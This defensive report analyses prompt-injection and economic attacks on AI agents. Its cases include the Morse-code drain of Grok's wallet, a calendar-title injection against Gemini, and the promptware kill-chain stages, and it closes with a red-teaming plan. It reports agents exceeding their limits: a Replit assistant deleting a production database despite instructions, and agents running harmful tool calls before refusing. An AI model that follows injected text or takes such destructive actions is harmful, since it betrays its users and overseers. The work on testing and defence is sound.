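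None of these accounts describes a prompt injection or explains what the internal AI tool could do, what the attackers asked of it, or whether it was an agent that could act by itself. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used the tool just as the employee would. In that case the tool would have worked as designed but for the wrong person, much as Claude for Chrome did when another extension forged a click. The theft fits only loosely with attacks on payment systems through inherited authority, and the accounts give no basis for counting the $6.34 billion as a loss to prompt injection.

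Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He recognized every other step, including the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and none of those steps needed a model. He calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, but his claim about the AI tool's role is modest.

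### Which safeguard closes which route

Companies can limit an agent's spending, require a signed statement of what it may buy, or have a person approve payments separately. Each measure stops some attacks but not others.

| Safeguard | Sending funds | Bad bargain | Computing budget | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on payments | Caps the loss | Caps the price | No effect | Caps the loss if the attacker can't change the limit |
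| Limit on model use | No effect | No effect | Caps the loss | No effect |
| Signed purchase mandate | Closes it if the mandate fixes the recipient and amount | Closes it only if the user recognises a bad deal | No effect | No effect if the attacker can produce valid signatures |
| Separate approval | Closes it if the approver can check the recipient | Helps if the approver knows a fair price | Impractical for every call | Closes it if the approver's device and credentials are separate |

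**Spending limits.** A limit on payments works best when the bank, card company or wallet enforces it, because an agent that can edit its own limit can raise it. The limit has to cover total spending as well as each payment. A list of approved recipients blocks all transfers to anyone else, but it causes a delay whenever the user wants to pay someone new.

When an agent bargains, the useful limit is the price at which its principal would rather refuse the deal. In the coffee-bean market, software that rejected any sale below $4 a bean would have prevented every loss by the sellers, however persuasive the buyer was. A buyer could still have talked them down to $4.01, so the limit would not have secured a good price. Setting the limit also requires knowing what the goods are worth. A company selling its own goods usually knows this, but someone who asks an agent to find a second-hand laptop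 may have only a rough idea.

Limits on tokens, model calls and running time are the only safeguard in the table that protects the computing budget. They cap the bill, but the agent stops working when it reaches the cap, which may be what the attacker wanted. If each agent in a multi-agent system has its own limit, the total they can spend grows with the number of agents. A hundred agents with a $5 limit each can spend $500 on one circulating message, so the owner or platform also needs a limit for the whole job.

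**Signed mandates.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by agents. The user's device uses a private key to sign a statement of what the user agreed to, called a mandate. The other parties to the payment can check that the mandate was signed with that key and hasn't been changed. If injected text makes the agent change the price or the shop, the order no longer matches the mandate.

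The protocol has separate mandates for users who are present at the purchase and users who aren't. A user who is present signs the exact basket of goods and its price, which leaves an attacker very little room to manipulate the purchase. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a pair of running shoes in a certain size for less than £100. An attacker can then exploit whatever the conditions allow. For example, a shop could persuade the agent to pay £99 for £30 shoes without breaking any of the user's conditions.

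A signature also shows only that somebody used the right key. Binance wrote in its *Security Incident Update*, posted the day after the theft, that it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers hadn't needed to copy the keys, because they had reached the service that signs with them. A mandate system would fail in the same way if an agent, or an attacker with the agent's permissions, could get a signature from the user's device without the user seeing it.

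A person can stop a payment to an unfamiliar account if the approval request reaches them through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a banking app that shows the recipient and amount from the bank's own records. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because the injected text may have shaped it too. The approver still needs an independent way to check whose account it is.

User approval works less well for deals that an agent negotiates. Few people will check the market price of every small purchase, and doing so would take up most of the time they hoped to save. Approval makes more sense for occasional large purchases.

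A payment system needs an approver whom the attacker can't also compromise. The Binance attackers controlled two developers' systems and used one person's credentials on another's computer, so requiring both developers to approve a transfer would have added little protection. Approval from someone on a different team, using a device reserved for approvals, would have been much harder to obtain. An internal AI tool that can act on both approvers' computers would remove that separation.

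## How the three threats combine in one attack

A careful company splits dangerous abilities between agents, so that no agent can both read strangers' messages and make payments. An attacker who wants money from such a system may need all three threats. The attacker uses prompt injection to get a request into the agent that reads messages, and that agent passes the request to the payment agent, which has more authority. If the payment agent complies, the money it sends to the attacker is the economic exfiltration.

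Each threat also occurs without the others. EchoLeak used injection to steal data through a single agent. Several fake accounts can mislead an agent by agreeing on a false statement, even if none of them gives it an instruction. The October 2026 theft from Binance was economic exfiltration on a huge scale, with no reported injection.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

Bankrbot is an agent that transfers cryptocurrency when people on X ask it to. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the xAI model that answers questions on X. In May 2026, an attacker sent Grok a post containing Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded the Morse code in a public reply, and the reply contained an instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens from Grok's wallet. Bankrbot sent 3 billion tokens, worth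 $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Grok may have only decoded a message for a user. Bankrbot made the costly mistake of treating a stranger's decoded text as an order from the wallet's owner. An orchestrator makes the same mistake when it acts on a fake error message that its file reader accurately reported.

An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers left out that block when they rewrote the agent. Bankr's software could also limit transfers to approved recipients, which would have stopped this transfer. But BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI, so probably nobody could have turned that setting on. About 80% of the funds were later returned.

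### The promptware kill chain

Security engineers often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a series of stages that a defender can interrupt at any point. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for computer networks in 2011. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which had five stages when it appeared in January. "Promptware" is their word for prompts that behave like malware. A revised version by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), under the same title, added reconnaissance and command and control to make seven:

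1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's prompt through direct or indirect injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid. The paper equates this stage with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model look for files, tools and other agents it can reach. In ordinary hacking, attackers usually do this before they break in.
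4. Persistence: the text survives into later sessions, either in something the agent might retrieve again, such as an email, or in memory that loads every time.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change its task.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. Action on the objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

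Attackers can skip or merge stages, though command and control requires persistence first.

### A calendar invitation traced through the stages

Brodt and colleagues apply their model to an attack on Google's Gemini assistants from *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The three tested the attack only on their own accounts. Nassi worked on both papers.

The attacker sends a calendar invitation with injected instructions in its title. When the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings, the title enters the prompt, giving the attacker initial access. The instructions give the assistant a new role and delay its action until after the victim's next ordinary reply. Brodt and colleagues count the change of role as privilege escalation. They also count the attack as persistent because the invitation stays in the calendar, where a later question can bring it back into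 the prompt.

After the victim replies, the assistant opens the phone's Zoom app, which counts as lateral movement. Zoom then streams video of the victim, which is the attack's objective. The attack covers five of the seven stages, without reconnaissance or command and control.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In response, Google added classifiers that look for injections in the input and expanded the confirmations users see before a sensitive action.

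This example also shows how loosely the stages are defined. Here, lateral movement means that the assistant opened an app on the same phone through a tool call it already had permission to make. In an agent worm, the same term means infecting agents that belong to other people. A company would need very different safeguards against the two.

### How the researchers chose and counted the attacks

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one included. They call these cases prominent but don't explain how they chose them. They give inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in their tables. No attack had more than five stages.

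The totals depend heavily on what counts as a stage. EchoLeak has four, partly because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox, but by that standard almost any email attack is persistent. Excluding persistence that depends on retrieval would reduce the number of attacks with four or more stages from 22 to 17. *SoK* (2026), a review of attack classifications, also notes that the paper never defines "tool confusion", its label for privilege escalation in the Freysa game.

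Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. None of their three cases from 2023 had more than three stages. The share with at least four then rose modestly, from seven of 12 attacks in 2024 to 15 of 21 later attacks. Some of the increase could come from the choice of cases. The evidence for two of the stages is also thin, since only one attack included reconnaissance and only two included command and control through prompts.

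*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) has stronger evidence that multi-step attacks are feasible. Its researchers confirmed 479 such attacks on Claude Code and Codex, 417 of which took three or more steps (these steps don't correspond to the seven stages). In 81% of the attacks, the agent also fully completed the user's original task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers kept only attacks that worked, so these figures don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

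### What the model adds and where it fits badly

An injection could combine an agent's abilities to save notes and fetch web pages by saving a note that makes the agent fetch new instructions from the attacker every day. A reviewer might see little danger in either ability alone. The kill chain makes the combination easier to see than a list of vulnerabilities does, because a list describes each flaw separately.

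The model also shows which stages defenders have neglected. Brodt and colleagues found many safeguards against initial access and privilege escalation, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. In a Lawfare article, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain at a later stage.

The model is less useful for theft of money. Freysa is the only one of the 36 cases whose listed outcome is a transfer of funds, and it had three stages. If an attacker can talk directly to an agent that can transfer funds, the attack has little need to persist or spread. The number of stages therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much damage an attack can do.

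A manipulated bargain hardly fits these stages. The seller's message reaches the buyer's agent because the buyer asked for offers, and the agent breaks no rule by paying £99 for £30 shoes. A defender who watched for the first six stages would see an ordinary purchase. Attacks on a computing budget also fit poorly, because every model call costs the victim money even if the attack never reaches the final stage.

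The theft from Grok's wallet had several stages, but in a different order. The wallet reportedly got its wider transfer permissions from a membership token that somebody had given it before the injection, so the attacker didn't need a jailbreak to get them. *ChainWatch* (2026) adapts the model to MCP and puts reconnaissance and trust-building before injection, which fits the Grok case better. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats all the stages as optional and allows them in any order, which is more accurate but makes the model more like a checklist than a sequence.

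### Multiplying the stages

A chain with several uncertain stages succeeds less often than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entry succeeds 3% of the time. Half of the attempts that get in then gain the authority to request a payment, and 20% of those requests result in one. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is:

0.03 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3%

Out of 1,000 emails, 30 would get in, 15 of those would gain the authority, and 3 of those would produce a payment. Halving any of the three rates halves the number of payments, so a company can start with whichever stage is cheapest to improve. An attacker who can keep sending emails still has a good chance of succeeding eventually.

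*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analyses about 462,000 submissions to a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant take an unauthorised action. The assistant retrieved 98% of the emails, and its defences failed to detect about half of those. Of all submissions, 1.7% got past the defences and triggered a tool call, and in 0.7% the call also had the address and content the attacker wanted. A test that only measured whether emails got past the defences would therefore have greatly overstated the assistant's vulnerability.

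### Shared models and shared permissions

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate comes from attempts that passed the previous stage. If testers measure the stages separately, multiplying assumes that the stages are independent. If the three invented rates came from separate tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 3%, depending on how many of the emails that get in also succeed at the later stages.

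In the email challenge, about 10% of all submissions triggered a tool call, including many that the defences detected. Treating the stages as independent gives an estimate that about 5% got past the defences and triggered a call, three times the actual figure. Perhaps text forceful enough to make the assistant act was also easier to detect.

Shared models can have the opposite effect, because text that fools one agent will often fool another agent running the same model. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique marker in injected text and tracked it through pairs of agents. The first agent saved a summary of a web page to shared memory, and the second read the memory and sent a report. With GPT-5-mini, the marker reached the memory in three of 20 runs, then appeared in an outgoing tool call in all three. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, it reached an outgoing tool call in every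 run. With two Claude models, it never reached the memory. The second agent therefore never stopped a marker that the first had saved to memory.

Testing the second stage alone would have been misleading. When Wang planted the injection directly in memory, DeepSeek Chat never acted on it in 24 runs, yet the attack through two agents worked in all eight runs. The samples are small, and the eight successes may include runs in which the second agent only copied the marker into a legitimate report.

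Using a different model for each agent reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that broke the most resistant model often worked on the others too.

Shared permissions can remove a stage. If the mail agent and the payments agent use the same login, an attacker who controls the mail agent already has the authority to request a payment. In the invented example, this raises the success rate of that stage from 50% to 100% and doubles the overall success rate to 0.6%. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind, in which agents shared one cloud computer and a chief executive's bank balances ended up in the company's Slack.

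A shared connection can also expose many users at once. On 19 May, two weeks after the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. If he is right, anyone who treated the wallets as 14 independent risks would have badly underestimated the chance of losing them all.

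### Which safeguard interrupts which stage

| Stage | Safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Filters on incoming text | Adaptive attacks and false statements |
| Privilege escalation | Training the model to rank instructions; lowering the agent's privileges when it reads untrusted text | Harmful actions that the remaining privileges allow |
| Reconnaissance | Limiting each session to the data it needs | Anything sensitive within that data |
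| Persistence | A sandbox that discards changes; labels on files containing outside text | Attacks that finish in one session |
| Command and control | Blocking access to outside sites | New instructions sent by email |
| Lateral movement | A fixed graph of allowed agent calls; separating instructions from data in messages | Calls that the task needs; attacks through agents with other owners |
| Action on the objective | Payment limits; approval on a separate device | Small thefts and bad bargains |

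A safeguard that blocks one stage of an attack stops only the attacks that need that stage. A sandbox would have made no difference in the Freysa game, for example, because the player didn't need anything to persist after the session. Limits on payments are a good first safeguard against large thefts, because a thief who uses the agent to pay has to get past them however the attack began.

Safeguards can also fail together. If a company uses one model to filter emails and the same model to review payments, an email that fools the filter may fool the reviewer too. A payment limit that the bank enforces still works if both fail.

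## Why organisations often do not test for these attacks

A company can check whether its safeguards work by attacking its own agents, a practice security engineers call red-teaming. Few agent developers publish evidence of such testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documents on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Platforms for automating business tasks had the largest gaps.

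A developer may have run tests even if its entry is empty. The researchers used only public information and what developers told them, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. HubSpot, for example, says an outside company ran a penetration test (an authorised break-in attempt) on its Breeze agents but gives no methods or results, so customers can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection.

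There is less evidence about the companies that deploy agents. Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* found that 83% of surveyed organisations had planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. Cisco's *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026*, an advertisement for an April webinar, repeats the figures in the present tense. However, SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026* reports that the plans were for 2025, so the figures are fairly old.

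They also measure confidence, which is a poor indicator of whether a company tests its agents. A company that tested and found serious flaws might feel less ready than one that had never tested. The share of companies that test could therefore be well above or below 29%.

### The 73% figure

Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* states that prompt injection appears in over 73% of the production AI deployments assessed in security audits. It credits this figure to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* has almost the same sentence, also credited to OWASP, but without a percentage. SoftwareSeni attributes the 73% figure to Cisco.

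OWASP's 2025 list doesn't support the claim. The list came from brainstorming, votes and feedback from professionals (OWASP, 2024). Its entry on prompt injection describes how the attack works and what to do about it, but doesn't estimate how many deployments are vulnerable.

The 73% figure is not usable as evidence. The data in the 2026 list are recorded incidents, which can't show what share of deployments is vulnerable because they leave out deployments where nothing happened or nobody noticed. The percentage would mean little anyway without a description of the audits. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke all 13 models at least once, so a long enough audit might find nearly every agent vulnerable, while a short one might find few.

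### Responsibility split between companies

One common explanation for missing tests is that no single company controls the whole agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models and HubSpot's platform, and the customer decides what each agent does and whether it needs approval to act. OpenAI can test the model but doesn't know what each customer will connect it to. The customer knows that, but can't inspect the model. If the customer adds another company's MCP server, that company may know little about the model or the agent's other connections.

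Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that 20 support MCP. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe safeguards that customers can set up, but do not mention a sandbox or other containment. Staufer and colleagues argue that these dependencies leave no one party clearly responsible for the risk.

The division of work is well documented, but its effect on testing is the researchers' judgement. Some of the earlier cases are consistent with that judgement. Customers had to turn on the guardrail that stopped Unit 42's attacks on the Amazon application, and ServiceNow considered its agents' ability to recruit each other to be intended behaviour.

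Someone inside the company is usually responsible for AI risk on paper. Nearly all of the 650 chief information security officers surveyed for Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026) said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk. But that responsibility doesn't give them access to an agent's model or to the supplier's test results.

Organisations can also overlook this testing when separate teams handle AI safety and AI security. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises an OWASP report from June that argues against this separation when agents act on live data. In OWASP's example, a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. There was no attacker, but an injection could have used the same permissions.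 If a safety team treated the deletion as a model error and a security team ignored it because nobody broke in, neither would test what else those permissions allowed.

### Agents the security team doesn't know about

Security teams can't test agents they don't know about. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, claims that thousands of agents go into use every week without oversight from IT or security staff, but it gives no source for the number.

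Many agents plausibly go unnoticed because they are easy to start using. Staufer and colleagues included only agents that people without software engineering expertise could use with little setup. An employee who connects one to a work mailbox may not think of it as installing software.

A team may also know about an agent without knowing about everything inside it. In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a package that CrewAI and dozens of other agent frameworks use to connect to language models. The versions stayed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, for three hours. In that time they were downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security, though one organisation can account for many downloads. This was an attack on the software supply chain, not a prompt injection, but it shows how quickly an untested component can reach agents.

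### Tests designed for chatbots

The explanation with the best data is that most published tests examine the model without the rest of the agent. Staufer and colleagues found few tests that covered an agent together with its tools, and warn that documents about the model alone could falsely reassure buyers.

What companies test also depends on what they mean by safety. The leading AI developers concentrate on catastrophic misuse and unintended model behaviour, while business platforms concentrate on data security and compliance with general standards. Of the 30 agents, only five had no documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published safety results. A company can pass an audit of how it stores data without anyone having tested its agent against a hostile email.

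Even tests of a complete agent usually cover one agent at a time, so they miss attacks that spread from one agent to another. All of this evidence is about what developers publish, so it doesn't show which tests their customers run, or whether more customers would run tests if better ones were available.

### Varying results and live systems

Prompt injections are usually harder to confirm than ordinary software flaws. A tester who finds a badly written database query can normally trigger the fault again on demand, but a prompt injection might fail ten times and then work. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a team that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 67% chance of seeing all of them fail.

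Researchers have measured this variation many times, including in the repeated attacks from the Gray Swan competition. Whether it discourages companies from testing is a matter of opinion. It could equally lead them to run one quick test, see no successful attack and stop.

Companies may also avoid testing because they fear damaging live systems. If a test attack on a live agent succeeds, the agent actually sends the email or deletes the file. Even Microsoft's test worm cost the agents' principals money. A company can build a separate copy with invented data, but this takes work, and the copy may not have the same permissions as the original. These are sensible reasons for caution, but it is unclear how often they prevent a test.

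### Incidents without a vulnerability number

Many companies decide what to fix from the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers known software flaws. A scanner compares the software a company runs with the catalogue and reports any version with a known flaw. If an attack has no number, the scanner reports nothing, and the company has to weigh testing for it against fixing a long list of flaws that do have numbers.

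In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Rock Lambros, who co-leads OWASP's list, explains why injections often have no CVE number. A CVE describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, but an injection may involve no faulty version and have no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. Monitoring software may also miss the injection, because it typically looks for errors and malformed output, and an agent that follows injected text can carry on working normally.

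For OWASP's ranking, about 29 practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it came twelfth when the project ranked risks by 6,639 classified incidents from public databases. The two rankings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

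OWASP still ranked prompt injection first. Cyber Security News reports that votes made up about 75% of the final score and incidents about 25%, so the ranking mostly reflects expert judgement.

The low incident count has at least three possible explanations. Lambros thinks the databases were built to record a different kind of problem. OWASP's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, suggests that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones become public. Harmful injections may also be less common than experts think. We can't tell from the ranking which of these explanations is right, and OWASP's doesn't fit well with the idea that most organisations neglect the problem.

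Only one of the eight incidents in OWASP's review of the first quarter of 2026 reportedly had a CVE. Claw Times lists it as a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building agents. This is less direct evidence than it seems, because several of the other incidents would not normally get a CVE. In one, criminals used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so Claude was not the target. In another, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's inbox. Claw Times describes only one of the eight, GrafanaGhost, as an indirect prompt injection.

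The OWASP GenAI Security Project also states that the review isn't meant to be exhaustive, so one in eight is not an estimate of the share of injections that get a CVE. Some do, including EchoLeak and, according to Vectra AI, serious flaws in GitHub Copilot and the Cursor coding tool. Vendors could fix EchoLeak and similar flaws by changing something specific in the product, such as how Copilot filtered links. An injection that works only because the model trusts a convincing email is much harder to describe in a CVE entry.

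### The case for restricting permissions instead

Some companies may have a good reason not to spend much on testing. If a company already assumes that some injections will succeed, paying testers to confirm it could waste money that the company could spend on restricting the agent.

Lambros similarly recommends checks on the actions an agent can take, permissions that match the task, and a limit on the harm any one failure can cause. These restrictions are worth having wherever injection ranks among the risks, and they also help when there is no attacker. The Replit assistant couldn't have deleted the production database without permission to change it, and a test for injections might never have revealed that risk.

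However, restrictions can fail too, and a company may not find out until it tests them. A single test message after Bankrbot's rewrite could have revealed that its block on Grok's replies was missing. ServiceNow's customers might have thought their ticket-reading agents were harmless until AppOmni tested one. In its 2025 list, OWASP advises companies to give a model only the permissions it needs, then attack the system regularly to see whether the access controls work.

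The argument for restricting agents is therefore a good reason to change what companies test. A company with a small budget should restrict its agents first, then check what a hijacked agent could still do, which doesn't require a precise attack success rate. The rate matters more for a company whose agent must read untrusted text, use private data and act without approval, because that company relies more on the model's resistance to attacks.

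Lambros also advises companies to weigh data on their own exposure more heavily than any published ranking. A company has little such data unless it has inventoried its agents and run some tests.

### Official advice and legal duties

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. MeriTalk reports that the guidance is for developers, vendors and operators, so it covers all the main parties that share responsibility for an agent. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, it focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. That scope is broader than the model-only tests most developers publish. The guidance urges organisations to be careful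 but doesn't create a legal duty.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary, although Obsidian Security claims that it now "mandates" controls against prompt injection. NIST is also adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems through its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project. Vectra AI expected a public draft in the US fiscal year that ended in September 2026. US federal agencies have to follow NIST's security controls, but most private companies have to only if a contract requires it.

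Laws on data protection and cybersecurity do create duties, though most apply to computer systems in general and don't mention prompt injection.

| Law | Who it covers | Duty before an incident | Duty after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data under EU rules | Security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests where appropriate | Tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
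| EU NIS2 Directive, through national laws | Essential and important organisations, such as energy suppliers | Procedures to assess whether security measures work | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Testing, and protection against attempts to manipulate the system | Report serious incidents |

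The GDPR comes closest to a general duty to test. If an agent can read customers' personal data, its owner has to consider whether regular security tests are appropriate. An organisation that has never tested such an agent for prompt injection might struggle to show that its security matches the risk. But the law doesn't specify which attacks to test for or how often.

The AI Act is more specific about AI but covers fewer agents. Software that screens job applicants generally counts as high-risk, so its provider would have to consider attacks like David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction. An ordinary inbox assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Vectra AI gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for many high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a later date may now apply.

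Reporting deadlines don't require companies to test in advance, but they may be hard to meet without tests or logs. An agent could leak a customer's data through an ordinary tool call and show nothing unusual in its reply. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which might happen months later or never.

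## How to red-team an agent system

Chatbot red-teamers look for prompts that make the chatbot write something harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agent red-teamers have to look for harmful actions, which may take several tools, agents or sessions to produce.

Suppose a hotel company wants to test an assistant that buys supplies such as towels and soap. The assistant reads suppliers' emails and websites, compares quotes, keeps notes on each supplier and places orders. It sends invoices to a separate payments agent, which can pay up to £1,000 per invoice and £5,000 a day without human approval. The company and its results are fictional.

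### Authority and limits

The testers need written permission from the owner of every system they will attack. The hotel company can give permission for its own assistant and mailboxes, but not for its suppliers' websites or its bank. The testers therefore invent suppliers and run those suppliers' websites themselves. They also check what the model provider's terms allow.

The permission should state which methods are forbidden, when the tests will run and who can stop them. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing down what the attacker can do and which tools they have, how far testers may deceive people, and what counts as success. The hotel company lets its testers pose as suppliers by email but doesn't let them phone its staff.

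Automated attackers need limits too, and written instructions may not be enough. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that researchers give to people and to AI attackers. It suggests that instructions for people may serve to prevent harmful or out-of-scope actions, while those for AI attackers may be needed to get past their safety training. It is therefore safer to enforce the limits in software, with a spending cap and a network connection that reaches only the test system.

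### Inputs, tools, permissions and connected agents

The testers next list everything that can put text into the assistant's prompt and everything the assistant can do.

| Part of the system | At the hotel company | What the testers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Emails and attachments, supplier websites, tool descriptions, saved notes | Who can write to each one |
| Tools | Reading and sending email, opening web pages, saving notes, placing orders, requesting payments | What each tool can change |
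| Permissions | The purchasing manager's mailbox, the order system, the list of approved suppliers | Which of them the work requires |
| Connected agents | The payments agent, suppliers' sales agents | What each agent accepts from the others |

The testers should take this list from the running system's configuration and logs, because design documents may be out of date. At the hotel company, they find a serious weakness this way before attacking anything. The configuration lets the assistant edit the list of approved suppliers, a permission that a developer needed during setup and nobody removed. The payments agent pays only suppliers on that list, so anyone who could steer the assistant might be able to choose who gets paid.

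### Harms that a program can check

Testers also have to decide which outcomes matter, because an average success rate can hide large differences in harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average.

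One of those tasks only sent a harmless email to a stranger. Another ran a malicious program, which was dangerous and often succeeded. A third emailed the user's largest files to a stranger, deleted them and demanded a ransom. Attacks rarely succeeded in stealing files, but a single success would do more damage than many harmless emails.

The hotel company's testers describe each harm as a result that a program can check:

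- A payment reaches an account the testers control.
- The assistant orders goods that no hotel requested.
- One supplier's confidential quote reaches another supplier.
- The assistant pays more than 20% above a reference price.
- A single purchase uses more than £10 of model time.
- A false note about a supplier is still in memory at the next session.

They also write 50 ordinary purchasing tasks to catch any repair that makes the assistant safer by stopping it from doing its job.

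### An isolated copy

Red-teamers should run the attacks on a copy of the system with fake data, fake money and no working passwords for the real system. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this on a large scale. The open-source platform, released in May 2026, covers 14 domains, such as finance, travel and customer service. Its more than 50 simulated environments imitate products like Gmail, PayPal and Slack, including the names, descriptions and output formats of their tools.

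Testers can reset each environment to a saved state so that every attack starts with the same inbox and bank balance. After each attack, a program checks what changed, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through. Checking these changes is more reliable than reading the agent's reply. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits carry out a harmful tool call and only then refuse.

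The platform's benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks, of which 1,998 are indirect. The indirect attacks succeeded least often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 (17.7%) and most often against Google's kit with Gemini 3 Pro (55.7%). The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent, at 25.2%, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has a lower rate for indirect attacks in the paper's own results. GPT-OSS-120B had a fairly low rate of 28.5%, but it completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because it couldn't carry them out.

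The harness also seemed to matter. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw. This comparison probably favours OpenClaw, because the researchers developed the attacks against an agent such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's kit and then replayed them unchanged on the others. Even so, the gap is a good reason to test the whole agent and not only its model.

Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the project, and the model calls cost about $120,000. A company testing one assistant needs far less time and money. The hotel company copies five tools and fills a mailbox with invented messages. It keeps the model, instructions, permissions and payment limits the same as in the real system, since any difference could change the result.

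The copy may still differ from real work in unexpected ways. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends a later stage called shadow mode, in which the agent processes real inputs but software blocks every action with an outside effect. The hotel company could use this stage to check whether real suppliers send attachment types that the copy lacked.

### Fixed tests, human experts and automated attackers

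A fixed set of known attacks is easy to run and makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent but, as Nasr and colleagues showed, it is a poor test of how an agent handles an attacker who adapts. CAISI measured the difference with help from the UK's AI Security Institute. The teams developed new attacks on some of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, then tried them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. The model they tested is now old, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

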